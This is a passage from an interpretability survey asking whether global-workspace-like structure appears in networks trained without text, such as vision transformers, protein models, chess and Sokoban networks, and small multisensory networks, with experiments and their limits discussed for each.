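A proper test needs a lens whose outputs are pictures. The original recipe finds the direction that on average raises a word's score, and it works for anything else that one can score. For models that draw with image tokens, the formula needs almost no change, since the output matrix already has a row for each image token. The trouble is that one such token may stand for a small patch of brown fur, which means about as little as a single letter does. It would be more useful to choose a property of the whole picture, such as how far to the left the dog stands, and train a scorer *s* to measure it. The lens vector for that property at layer *l* is then

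*v*ₗ = average of ∂*s*(picture) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*)

where the average runs over positions and over many prompts that lead to a picture. If the model passes its instructions to a separate generator, the calculation runs back through the generator as well. If it draws token by token, it has to choose the early tokens before the later ones exist, and a derivative can't pass through a choice. The averaging that Gurnee and colleagues used for longer words would avoid this obstacle. One could average the activity before the model draws a dog on the left, do the same for a dog on the right, and subtract.

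Finding such a direction wouldn't be enough to show that the model has a visual workspace, because any model that draws must represent what it is about to draw. The direction could just be the counterpart of Claude's last few layers, which only prepare the next word. If it is part of a visual workspace, changes made along it should also affect tasks other than drawing. Suppose the model has to imagine an arrangement of shapes and then draw it, describe it, or judge whether a second arrangement matches. If using the direction to swap the imagined arrangement for another changes all three results, the content is available for general use, but if only the drawing changes, the direction is specific to drawing.

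To show that the content isn't verbal, researchers would also need to use arrangements that are hard to name, such as the exact outline of an irregular blob. The model might hold "dog on the left" as a few words and turn them into a picture at the end. Researchers could split the model's representation of the outline into a J-space part and a remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did with concepts in Claude. If there is a visual component, the remainder should matter in its own right, at least when the task is to compare or reproduce shapes.

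### Inheritance from a language model

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret because, as Gandikota and Bau point out, modern vision-language models begin as trained language models, which engineers then adapt to take in images. If the language model already has a shared format made of words, the easiest way to reduce errors on pictures is probably to translate them into that format. The finished system would then use words for pictures because it learned language first, even if a system that learned both together would have developed a different format.

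Task vectors provide some direct evidence of inheritance. These are internal states that encode what a model should do, such as "give the capital", after it has read a few examples. Grace Luo and colleagues found that a vector taken from written examples could make a vision-language model perform the same task on a picture. A vector from the original language model also worked in the vision-language model built from it, so the adapted model had kept at least part of the code that the language model used before it received any images.

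Shared history can't explain the rotation experiment in the same way, because its text-only models came from different families than Qwen. But its lens vectors for patches are defined by their effect on Qwen3-VL's written answers, so they pass through the adapted language model too. Most of the transfer also survives without the middle layers of the text-only models. When Murphy and Brostow used only the matrix that turns those models' final vectors into token scores, the edits succeeded in 71–78% of tests, depending on the size of the receiving model, compared with 77–84% for the full lens vectors. Much of what transfers is therefore the similarity between words at the output, which is little evidence about a workspace.

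Huang and Wang followed a vision-language model through the stage of training that connects images to text. Object names became readable early, but the model learned only later to reliably select the one relevant to a question. A language model can already pick out the relevant part of a written passage before this stage, so the delay suggests that the model either needs further training to use its existing mechanism on images or builds a new one for them. Applying the lens to the same language model before and after it learns to take in images could help decide between these explanations by showing whether the same layers and heads do the selecting.

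The most direct way to remove the confound is to train two image-generating models of the same design on the same mixture of text and pictures, one from scratch and one from an already trained language model. If only the model trained from scratch develops a visual component, inheritance from the language model has kept one from appearing. If neither does, that would count against the output-format explanation, which ties the format to what a model produces rather than what it learned first. A third model could learn to generate pictures first and language afterwards. Inheritance would then favour a visual hub, to which language would have to adapt.

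Results from existing vision-language models weaken one narrow version of the language explanation, in which only content that arrives as words can enter the shared format. A model shown a flag can represent the country in that format and use it to answer a question about the capital. A broader version, in which the format comes from learning language, remains possible because every model here learned from text and learned about pictures largely through captions, questions and answers. Training from scratch would remove the inherited language model but not the captions, so testing whether images alone are enough requires a network that has never received text.

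## Vision models trained without text

Many capable vision models are trained without text. Some learn to sort photographs into categories, some to predict hidden parts of an image, and others to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture. Most are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They usually add a class token, which collects information for the final output and contains no part of the image. If one of these models had a workspace-like structure, learning from text could not be the cause.

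Human language still influences some of these models. ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of this research, has 1,000 categories, and a classifier receives only a number for each. But the categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so the classifier learns distinctions that English nouns already make. Self-supervised models such as Meta's DINOv2 avoid this problem because they learn from unlabelled images.

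Nobody appears to have measured synergy between internal components, ignition or broadcast in a vision transformer or video model trained without text. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' search for a synergistic core and Rahbar's measurements of abrupt transitions covered only language models. The Jacobian lens is the only tool from workspace research that has been applied to vision models trained without text, and those experiments don't test capacity, selection or broadcast. The remaining evidence is even less direct. It concerns where useful information sits in a network, whether a few positions collect information about the whole image, and how closely vision and language models resemble each other.

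### A Jacobian lens without words

The Jacobian lens works for any output that can be scored, so in an image classifier, category scores can replace word scores. Averaging over many images how small changes to the patches affect a category's score gives that category's lens vector.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow calculated these vectors for 19 ImageNet classifiers and compared them with the lens vectors of 23 language models, using 161 category names. For each name, they found the ten other names with the most similar vectors. On average, a classifier and a language model agreed on about three of the ten, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

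They also used a rotation, fitted on other categories, to carry a language model's vector into a classifier. Adding this vector to every image patch multiplied the odds of the target category, relative to the alternatives, by about 20. Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models, but it was far weaker than steering with a model's own vectors. The borrowed vector raised the logarithm of the odds by 3.1, compared with 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. Two-thirds of the increase also went to the target's close relatives in WordNet. If the target was one breed of dog, for example, much of the increase would have gone to dogs in general.

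Similar results in video models make it less likely that the effect depends on attention. Murphy and Brostow studied eight classifiers that assign short clips to human actions, including a convolutional network with no attention layers. A single rotation mapped that network's vectors for unfamiliar actions into transformers. This produced the intended action in 57–98% of clips on four of the five transformers, but the rate was much lower on the fifth.

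Vectors also transferred between models when the experiment was repeated on actions such as pushing something from left to right, where shuffling the frames ruins a model's accuracy. The shared arrangement therefore extends to events as well as the appearance of objects.

These experiments show that networks trained without text can have output-related directions arranged partly like those of language models. They don't establish that the networks reason with what those directions represent, just as steering a small language model towards a word doesn't establish that it reasons with the word's meaning. No experiment replaced one internal representation with another and checked whether several different answers changed accordingly.

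The lens also loses one of its main advantages when applied to a classifier. A classifier answers only once, so the lens can't pick out concepts the model might mention later. If "canoe" is readable in the middle layers, it might be an intermediate result or a candidate answer, and the lens alone can't show which.

The same method works for a network that chooses actions. It is harder to apply to image patches because they consist of continuous pixel values, not options from a fixed list. Researchers could score a property of the predicted patch, as with generated pictures, or avoid named outputs entirely.

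Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, took the second approach with a small version of DINOv2, whose output is a vector. They wanted to measure how different two images look to people, but their method also shows how to build a lens without labels. If *J* is the Jacobian from an early patch to the output vector, they calculate

*M* = average of *J*ᵀ*J*

For a small change *d* to the patch, *d*ᵀ*Md* gives the average squared change in the output. Suppose a patch has only two numbers. Changing the first by one unit moves the output by 3, and changing the second by one unit moves it by 1 in an unrelated direction. The squared effects are 9 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the sensitivity. In DINOv2's first block, 64 of 384 directions accounted for 76.5% of the sensitivity, compared with 16.7% if the network were equally sensitive to every direction.

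Concentrating on those directions made the measure agree better with human judgements of image distortions, so the directions the lens finds are meaningful. But 64 sensitive directions are not the same as a workspace with room for 64 contents. Many of them could be active at once, and they were measured in a layer close to the pixels. Their influence on the final vector also doesn't show that several later processes use them. The method would be more relevant to a workspace if researchers used it to choose candidate directions in the middle layers, then changed the content along those directions and tested the effect on several tasks.

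### Why a classifier is a poor test

An image classifier, like a network that plays a single game, always performs the same task. It may combine information about fur, ears and shape to recognise a dog, but it never has to use the concept "dog" to answer different questions about the animal's food, its behaviour or what it might do next.

The general-intelligence explanation therefore doesn't predict a workspace in an ordinary classifier, however accurate. The language explanation doesn't either, so finding no workspace would hardly help to choose between them. Finding one would be more informative because it would suggest that architecture and training can produce the structure without text or a need for flexible reuse.

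Researchers use DINOv2's features to classify images, divide them into objects and estimate depth, but they usually add a separate output layer for each task after training. This range of uses makes DINOv2 look like a better candidate, but its own training never required it to select the information a particular task needs.

A stronger test would use one network that performs several visual tasks, with a nonverbal cue for which one to do. For example, the colour of a border could indicate whether to count the objects, find a matching shape or predict where an object will move. Researchers could then replace the network's internal representation of an object's shape. If the structure is a workspace, the change should affect matching and any prediction that depends on shape, but not counting.

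The coloured border is a simple symbol, but it has no grammar and doesn't need to be combined with other symbols. A control network with the same design and images, but only one task, would show whether the need to reuse information caused any workspace-like structure.

### Middle layers and the training objective

Language models often have their most useful representations in the middle, and the same layers sometimes compress their inputs. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested whether vision models share this pattern. They measured compression with an entropy calculated from all the token vectors at one layer:

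entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of the vectors' total squared length along their *i*th main direction. If every vector points the same way, the entropy is zero. If four equally long vectors are at right angles to one another, it is log 4. In Pythia, the entropy dips in the middle layers, and the dip becomes deeper during training and in larger models.

Skean and colleagues then examined five vision models on ImageNet. One was a supervised classifier, and three were self-supervised models that process the whole image at once, including DINOv2. In these four, classification accuracy from each layer's representations rose steadily towards the end of the network. The fifth, AIM, predicts image patches one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. Its middle layers had both a compression dip and the best classification accuracy.

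They conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts the next item from earlier ones, causes the pattern whether the items are words or image patches. BERT gives some support for this. It learns from text, but by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, and its layers compress much less than Pythia's.

This is reasonable evidence that text isn't necessary for a middle-layer dip, but it doesn't isolate autoregression as the cause. The visual evidence for autoregression comes from AIM, which differs from the other four models in more than its objective. Mamba also complicates the argument because it is autoregressive, yet the study's main text describes its profile as flatter than Pythia's. However, a figure caption describes pronounced changes in both.

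*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) collects further examples of useful middle layers, including those in iGPT, which predicts images in sequence, and the video model Toto. It also includes networks that learn to colour black-and-white pictures, a task that doesn't require predicting patches in order. A broader explanation is that the last layers of many models specialise in producing pixels or tokens, which leaves the most generally useful information in the middle layers. The pattern would then result from the output task, whether or not that task is autoregressive.

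Compression is also different from a workspace's limited capacity. The entropy measures how much the tokens in one input differ from one another, not how many contents compete for a shared channel. A single unusually long vector can lower the entropy. For 100 equally long vectors at right angles, it is 4.6, but making one of them ten times longer reduces it to about 3.0 without changing the others. A dip in entropy could therefore come from one extreme token, without any bottleneck.

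Jacobs and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision transformers have block-recurrent dynamics, in which stretches of their many layers behave like a smaller number of blocks applied repeatedly. This is a looser resemblance to the brain's workspace. The repetition could help a network imitate the loops that sustain a content there, but a network can also repeat a computation to refine a single answer. To show broadcast, a study would have to find one content reaching several different processes during the repetitions, and to show limited capacity, it would have to find contents competing.

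### Positions that describe the whole image

Some vision transformers use the vectors of a few ordinary patches to store information about the whole picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These vectors were usually in uniform areas, such as plain backgrounds, where neighbouring patches contained much the same information.

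To find out what these outliers encoded, the researchers trained simple classifiers on one patch vector at a time. The outliers were worse than ordinary patches at revealing their own position, with 22.8% accuracy instead of 41.7%, and less useful for reconstructing the original pixels. But they were often much better for identifying the subject of the whole image:

| Accuracy when classifying | Class token | Outlier patch | Ordinary patch |
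|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 86.0% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Aircraft | 87.3% | 79.1% | 17.1% |
| Cars | 91.5% | 85.2% | 10.8% |
| Textures | 85.2% | 84.9% | 63.1% |

Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network discards local information where it is redundant and reuses those positions to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They tested this by adding empty tokens, called registers, during training. The outliers disappeared from the image, and the model improved on tasks that need accurate local information. On one object-discovery test, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4.

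Registers resemble a workspace in that a few tokens hold information from the whole scene. But the number of registers doesn't measure their capacity, because one long vector could encode many objects at once. A classifier's success in reading information from the registers also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it. Darcet and colleagues used the class token and patch tokens as the model's output and discarded the registers after the final layer, so information in the registers could affect the output only by reaching those other tokens earlier, and their experiment doesn't trace that transfer.

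*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) later showed that fewer than ten neurons consistently produced the outliers in OpenCLIP, an image model trained with captions. By changing where these neurons were active, the researchers could move the outliers to any patch, or to an extra token that was not used in training. They found a similar mechanism in DINOv2, which was trained without text. A classifier using only DINOv2's added token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for one using a patch near the centre of the image.

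Silencing the neurons reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. The model therefore depends on something the neurons provide, but perhaps not on the information about the whole image. Jiang and colleagues report that an adjustment to the attention calculation can replace the outlier tokens. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. Outlier tokens may give such heads a harmless target, in which case removing them would lower accuracy even if no later process used their contents.

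Researchers could separate these possibilities by transplanting the register from a picture of a beach into the processing of a picture of a kitchen, keeping its length the same. If other patches then represented ambiguous objects as more beach-like, they would be using the register's content. If performance barely changed, the register would probably serve mainly as a place to direct attention. To show selective broadcast, the transplant would also have to affect several tasks that depend on the scene but not unrelated ones.

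Similar long vectors that attract excess attention appear in language models, so some of the mechanism probably comes from how transformers learn. But the first version of DINO lacked these outliers, and in DINOv2 they appeared only in the three largest of six models, after about a third of training. Outlier counts for different designs also depend on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors as outliers, so every model has some, whereas Darcet and colleagues used a fixed length cutoff to separate two visibly different groups.

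### Synergy in image generators

Riedl and Rosas say that researchers have applied information decomposition to diffusion transformers, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The work they cite does not measure synergy in a vision network, so that measurement is still missing.

*DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose denoising network is a U-Net, not a diffusion transformer. It measures how pairs of words in the prompt jointly affect the image. For example, "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "baseball" helps determine which one the model draws, so the pair provides information about the image that neither word gives alone.

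This experiment measures how information is divided among words in the input, rather than among parts of the network as in the synergistic core study. A model could respond to the combination of "baseball" and "bat" without having a synergistic core, and the result doesn't show that any part of the model broadcasts the intended meaning. The model also takes text prompts, so the experiment couldn't test whether workspace-like structures come from language even if it measured the model's internal parts.

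A much simpler image-producing network is a closer match. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) examines growing neural cellular automata, grids of identical cells that learn to grow and maintain a pattern. Each cell has 16 channels, and the study measured how pairs of channels predict their own future. Synergy was the largest component. Unique information was about half as large, and redundancy was smaller by a factor of ten.

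If the network's high synergy reflects genuine integration, then synergy requires neither language nor general intelligence, because the network only maintains a pattern. But the minimum-mutual-information rule can also produce high synergy and low redundancy when components do steady, independent jobs. The study doesn't provide a comparable map from early to late layers, so it doesn't show a small-scale version of the core in language models. It mainly bears on the claim that synergy is a sign of intelligence. Since such a limited system scores high, the measure can't support that claim without an additional test of what the synergy does.

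### Similar representations, different organisation

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they grow. A vision model might represent dogs as closer to wolves than to cars because of how they look, and a language model might do the same because of how people write about them. Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing which items each model treats as similar.

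Some measures of agreement between models give scores above zero by chance when samples are small, even for unrelated models. Murphy and Brostow correct for this by rescaling the overlap between nearest neighbours so that shuffled labels give an expected score of zero, as Gröger and colleagues did when they revisited the convergence hypothesis in 2026. After this correction, ImageNet classifiers and language models still partly agree. Lens directions also become more alike across language models as the models get larger, but most of the increase occurs below about a billion parameters. This pattern fits some convergence better than a steady approach to one common representation.

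Even perfect agreement about the world wouldn't show that two networks organise their information in the same way. Suppose one network stores a picture as a single vector *h* that a hundred circuits can read. Another gives each circuit a private copy, so its full state is (*h*, *h*, …, *h*). For two pictures with vectors *h* and *g*, the similarity between the full states in the second network is

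100 *h*·*g* / (√100 |*h*| × √100 |*g*|) = *h*·*g* / (|*h*| |*g*|)

Their similarity is the same in the first network, so a comparison of representations would give the two networks a perfect score, though only one has a shared channel. The score would still be perfect if every circuit rotated its copy into a different code. A swap like the one from France to China in Claude could distinguish the two networks.

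Self-supervised vision models can resemble language models in content without resembling them in how that content affects the output. Murphy and Brostow added a simple ImageNet classifier to 14 versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, leaving the original networks unchanged. The class-token activity resembled that of language models, with a neighbour score of 0.215. The lens vectors scored 0.140, less than the 0.174 they scored when the networks' trained layers were randomised. Larger models did slightly worse.

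An ImageNet classifier learns to output categories throughout training, whereas DINOv2 gets category labels only through a layer added afterwards. The difference in their lens results therefore somewhat supports the output-format explanation. Word-like directions seem to develop more readily when a network is trained to choose among named categories, even if it never sees the names.

The video model V-JEPA 2 is a partial exception. Its main network learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, and Meta later trained a classifier with four attention layers on top of it. The lens vectors in the main network agreed with those of two supervised video models about as well as those two agreed with each other. Replacing the main network's trained layers with random ones sharply reduced the agreement, so the added classifier can't account for all of it. But the study compared DINOv2 with language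 models and V-JEPA 2 only with other action classifiers. Running both comparisons on both models, with the same kind of added classifier, would show whether the difference comes from learning from video or from the more elaborate classifier.

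## Models of proteins and game-playing networks

Protein models and game-playing networks help separate the role of human language from that of the skills that language models learn along with it. Protein models predict sequences of symbols that no person composed, and some game-playing networks plan several moves ahead without using any language.

### What protein models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids of about 20 kinds, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2, a family of transformers, was trained on a large database of these strings to predict hidden letters from the visible ones.

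This training includes no labels for what a protein does or how it folds, but the strings contain clues. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a change in one often has to be offset by a change in the other. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) found in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* that ESM-2 stores statistics about such pairs, much as simpler and older models do. ESM-2 may therefore predict missing amino acids more from stored correlations than by reasoning in steps.

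This makes ESM-2 a reasonable test of whether predicting symbols is enough to produce a workspace, but a poor test of what flexible reasoning does. A workspace in ESM-2 would show that human language is unnecessary, but discrete symbols could still be the cause, because amino acids, like words, are discrete and can be recombined endlessly.

### The shape of the data at each layer

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) compared ESM-2 with iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image's pixels one at a time from a palette of 512 colours. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors of each protein or image into a single point. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of the cloud of points, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to specify a point in it. For example, points along a curled wire in a room have three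 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one.

The estimate uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, and its second nearest, *r*₂. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, then in *d* dimensions

P(*r*₂/*r*₁ > *x*) = *x*^(−*d*)

In one dimension, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In five dimensions, one point in 32 does, and in 20 dimensions, about one in a million does. We can therefore infer the dimension from the observed ratios of the two distances.

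In ESM-2 the dimension rose steeply over the first third of the network, to about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again near the output. In these low-dimensional layers, the network was also best at grouping proteins that share a distant ancestor but have very different sequences. About 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours there were relatives of this kind, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer.

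The largest iGPT model also peaked at 32, then dipped to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network, where images of the same kind of object were most likely to be neighbours. Before training, the profile was flat in both families. Valeriani and colleagues compare the trained networks to autoencoders, which compress their input and then rebuild it.

Intrinsic dimension also rises and falls across the layers of language models, but the details differ. In early checks by the same group, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had three peaks, and the sentiment of a sentence was clearest at the dip between the first two. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found a peak in the middle layers of every language model it examined and a later peak in some. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a peak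 of 19–22 dimensions in six models, whether their vectors had 768 numbers or 2,048.

These profiles don't establish that ESM-2 has a workspace. Its plateau begins at about the same depth as Claude's workspace band, and its six dimensions might suggest a small capacity. But language models often have their highest dimension in the middle layers, where ESM-2 has its lowest. The dimension also measures how inputs differ from one another, not how many contents a network holds at once. For example, a network that held only one colour at a time could still have a dimension of three, because colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness.

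The dimension would be the same whether many circuits shared one vector or each had its own copy, as would the scores that compare vision models with language models. An autoencoder also has a narrow middle, although only one decoder reads it. The shared profile is evidence that transformers trained to reconstruct their data tend to reorganise it in similar stages, but it is almost no evidence for or against broadcast.

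We also can't tell how many circuits read a feature from the fact that similar features appear in different models. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* reports that 78% of the features learned by ESM-2 match features in ESM-3, a later model that also handles protein structure, whereas 14.2% would match by chance.

A direct test would be to replace ESM-2's internal representation of one protein family with that of another and check whether its predictions along the whole chain changed to suit the new family. The Jacobian lens returned words for a protein's function in Claude, but it would be little help in finding that representation in ESM-2, because ESM-2's vocabulary contains little besides the amino acids.

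### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. It normally combines a network with a search program that tries out possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It was trained on games that Leela networks played against themselves, so its training data contained no human language.

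The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of the network does not. In one, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White's rook then checkmates on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move would think that the knight move just loses a knight.

To find where Leela keeps information about the later move, the researchers replaced its activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, this replacement at the square where White's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the average reduction was 0.55. A simple classifier could also predict the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of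 the network.

The route from the planned rook move to Leela's output is partly known:

1. By about layer 10, the vector at h4 holds information about the rook's arrival there.
2. Attention heads that follow the way a rook moves can carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.
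3. A head in layer 12 copies information from h4 to g6, where the knight is about to land. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of all the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.
4. The output stage scores the knight move using only the vectors at its starting square and at g6.

More than one process therefore reads the planned move, but all the known ones help to choose the next move.

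Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect further, to White's third move and more faintly to the fourth. The same head in layer 12 also carries information back from these later moves. This is a kind of flexible reuse, since one mechanism handles many contents, but broadcast would require a single content to be available to many mechanisms. When two lines of play were about equally good, the head usually handled each separately. Cruz cautions that the results can't fully distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

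A newer Leela network, BT4, shows a similar separation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its activity into interpretable features and found the 100 that most influenced each of the two moves it rated highest. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the distinct features in them, compared with 0.17% expected by chance. In positions where BT4 rated one move clearly above the other, silencing a feature changed later features in the same move's pathway by 67.1% on average, and those in the other move's pathway by 1.8%.

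The small overlap is little evidence against a shared channel, because two different contents would have different features even inside a workspace, as France and China do in Claude. The weak influence between pathways is better evidence, because if the two moves were competing for a narrow channel, silencing one should noticeably affect the other. Even so, the moves might compete only in less clear positions, or in a way that these features don't capture.

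Leela can also find a good move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer already favoured the solution but the final output didn't. Information about the later moves was still present and affected the output. The last layers favoured safer moves, and Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles when the researchers counteracted that preference. In a swap experiment on any network, an edit could similarly change an intermediate result as intended while later layers kept the answer the same.

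Adam Karvonen's Chess-GPT (2024) learned only from lists of moves in chess notation. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Karvonen found that the model represents the board internally and uses that representation in its computations. Chess-GPT therefore reconstructs the current position from text, whereas Leela receives the position as input and looks ahead. Because chess notation is itself a small written language, a workspace in Chess-GPT would be weaker evidence against the language explanation than one in Leela.

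### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a network called DRC that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its actions would do. DRC is a recurrent network, not a transformer. It runs its three layers three times before each action, and each layer keeps a small vector for every square of the maze.

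Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained classifiers on the vector at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting.

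They then built levels with a short route and a long one and edited the network's vectors to favour the long one. Edits in the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead.

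In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that individual numbers in these vectors, which they call channels, hold the plan directly. For example, one channel might be active wherever a box will be pushed down. When they erased what 59 of these path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. It solved 10.5% fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3% fewer when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels.

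Suppose the plan is to push a box down. The "box down" channel becomes active at the box's square. A "player down" channel copies this activity one square higher, where the player has to stand to push. Once the player is there, another channel picks out "down" as the next action. The network then copies that signal to every square of the maze, and the output stage reads it and moves the player down. The researchers tested each stage by editing it to produce a different action:

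| Stage | What the activity represents | Edits that changed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Box and player paths | Future pushes and steps, at the squares where they will happen | 88.1% |
| Next action | The coming step, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | The coming step, copied to every square | 99.7% |

The last stage resembles broadcast in that one signal reaches the whole maze. But DRC runs the same computation at every square, so the signal reaches many copies of one process instead of many different specialized processes. By then the network has already chosen its action, and the output stage makes the most use of the signal.

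Possible moves also compete in DRC. When two directions are possible at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other, and cutting the connections between them leaves both plans active. This is a little like ignition, in which one content suppresses its rivals, but in DRC the competition happens separately at each square. The network can plan routes for several boxes in parallel, and it stores later moves in separate long-term channels without suppressing the current ones. In a global workspace, contents from all over the maze would compete for the same limited capacity.

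### Planning without broadcast

A plan has to be stored somewhere until the network acts on it, but it doesn't have to be available for anything else. The France-to-China swap in Claude changed several different answers, whereas the known edits to plans in Leela and DRC change which move the network makes.

One clear counterexample would refute the idea that multi-step reasoning alone is enough to produce a workspace. If someone traced every use of the planned rook move in Leela and found that Leela used it only to choose the knight move, then Leela would be combining several steps without a shared channel. Some further condition would then have to explain why Claude has a shared channel. The obvious candidate is having to use the same result for many tasks.

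Leela and DRC are promising counterexamples, but researchers haven't shown that either lacks a shared channel, since finding one route doesn't rule out others. Both networks also have a second output, which predicts who will win in Leela and estimates future reward in DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that DRC calculates this estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels, which would mean that the second output also uses the plan.

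This is easy to test in Leela. Removing the information about the rook stored at h4 should make the knight sacrifice less likely. If the second output also reads the plan, the removal should lower White's predicted chance of winning too. Sandmann and colleagues found that this output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of the puzzles where Leela chose another move. But they gave the network that position as a new input, so the result doesn't show that the output reads a plan while Leela is still forming it. Even a positive result from the removal test would add only one more fixed reader, far short of the range of uses in Claude.

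The general-intelligence explanation predicts at most a weak workspace in a network that plays a single game, and the evidence so far is compatible with that. The evidence fits less well with the simplest architecture explanation, because every layer of Leela reads from and writes to a shared stream, as in a language model, yet the experiments have found specialised routes within it. However, Leela is trained differently from a language model, so the evidence doesn't rule out an explanation that depends on both architecture and training.

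The output-format explanation fits better. Leela stores future moves on the squares where the pieces will land, and its output stage scores moves by their squares. Its input is also laid out in squares, so the format could come from either the input or the output. DRC is more informative because its input shows only where things are, while its plan consists of directions, like its actions. But directions are also a natural way to describe any route, so the output format may not be why the plan uses them.

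The comparison between single-task and many-task vision networks would also work in chess. Researchers could train one network with Leela's design only to choose moves, and a second to also answer questions on request, such as which piece will be captured next or how soon the game will end. They could then edit a planned capture in the second network and check whether all the relevant answers changed.

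## Networks built or trained to combine senses and tasks

Researchers can test the effect of flexible reuse directly by keeping a network's design the same and changing only what it has to learn, which can show why a structure arises. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, using networks of ten or twenty artificial neurons. None of the networks processed language. Other groups have built a workspace into a network and measured whether it helps, which mainly shows what the workspace is good for.

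### More senses, more synergy

Proca and colleagues first trained networks on logic tasks. Some networks learned to copy the first of two bits and ignore the other, and others learned exclusive-or, which depends on both. The researchers then removed neurons one by one. Removing the most synergistic neurons first hurt performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially for exclusive-or.

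They also trained some networks with dropout, which silences random neurons during training and so encourages a network to store important information in several places. Dropout increased redundancy, and the copying networks could then lose more than half their neurons, starting with the most synergistic, before performance suffered, but the exclusive-or networks remained fragile.

The next experiment used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent stands between two barriers, each either a wall or a cardboard box. The reward is ahead if the barriers match and behind if they differ. Once agents had learned this rule, some moved on to a version with a third barrier, where the reward was behind if the number of boxes was odd. Their synergy rose significantly, although they never fully mastered the new task. Other agents kept the original rule but had to walk further to the reward.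 They learned this well, but their synergy did not change. In these experiments, synergy rose only when the new task added a source of information, so learning another task is not enough to raise it.

In the last experiment, the most useful one here, recurrent networks with ten neurons each had to judge which of two signals was stronger. The signals arrived through one of two channels, representing two senses, and in some tasks the other channel carried distracting signals. Each network learned two tasks, either one after the other or mixed together, for the same total number of training steps. When both tasks used the same channel, the training schedule made little difference to accuracy or synergy. When they used different channels, networks that learned the tasks in sequence partly forgot the first one, while networks that learned them together could do both and had more synergy.

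Proca and colleagues' networks had the same design, size and pair of tasks, and differed only in whether training made them keep both abilities at once. Some ended up with more synergy than others, and neither language nor architecture can explain the difference. This comparison bears more directly on the general-intelligence explanation than the likeness between Claude and a brain does, because Claude and the brain also share language.

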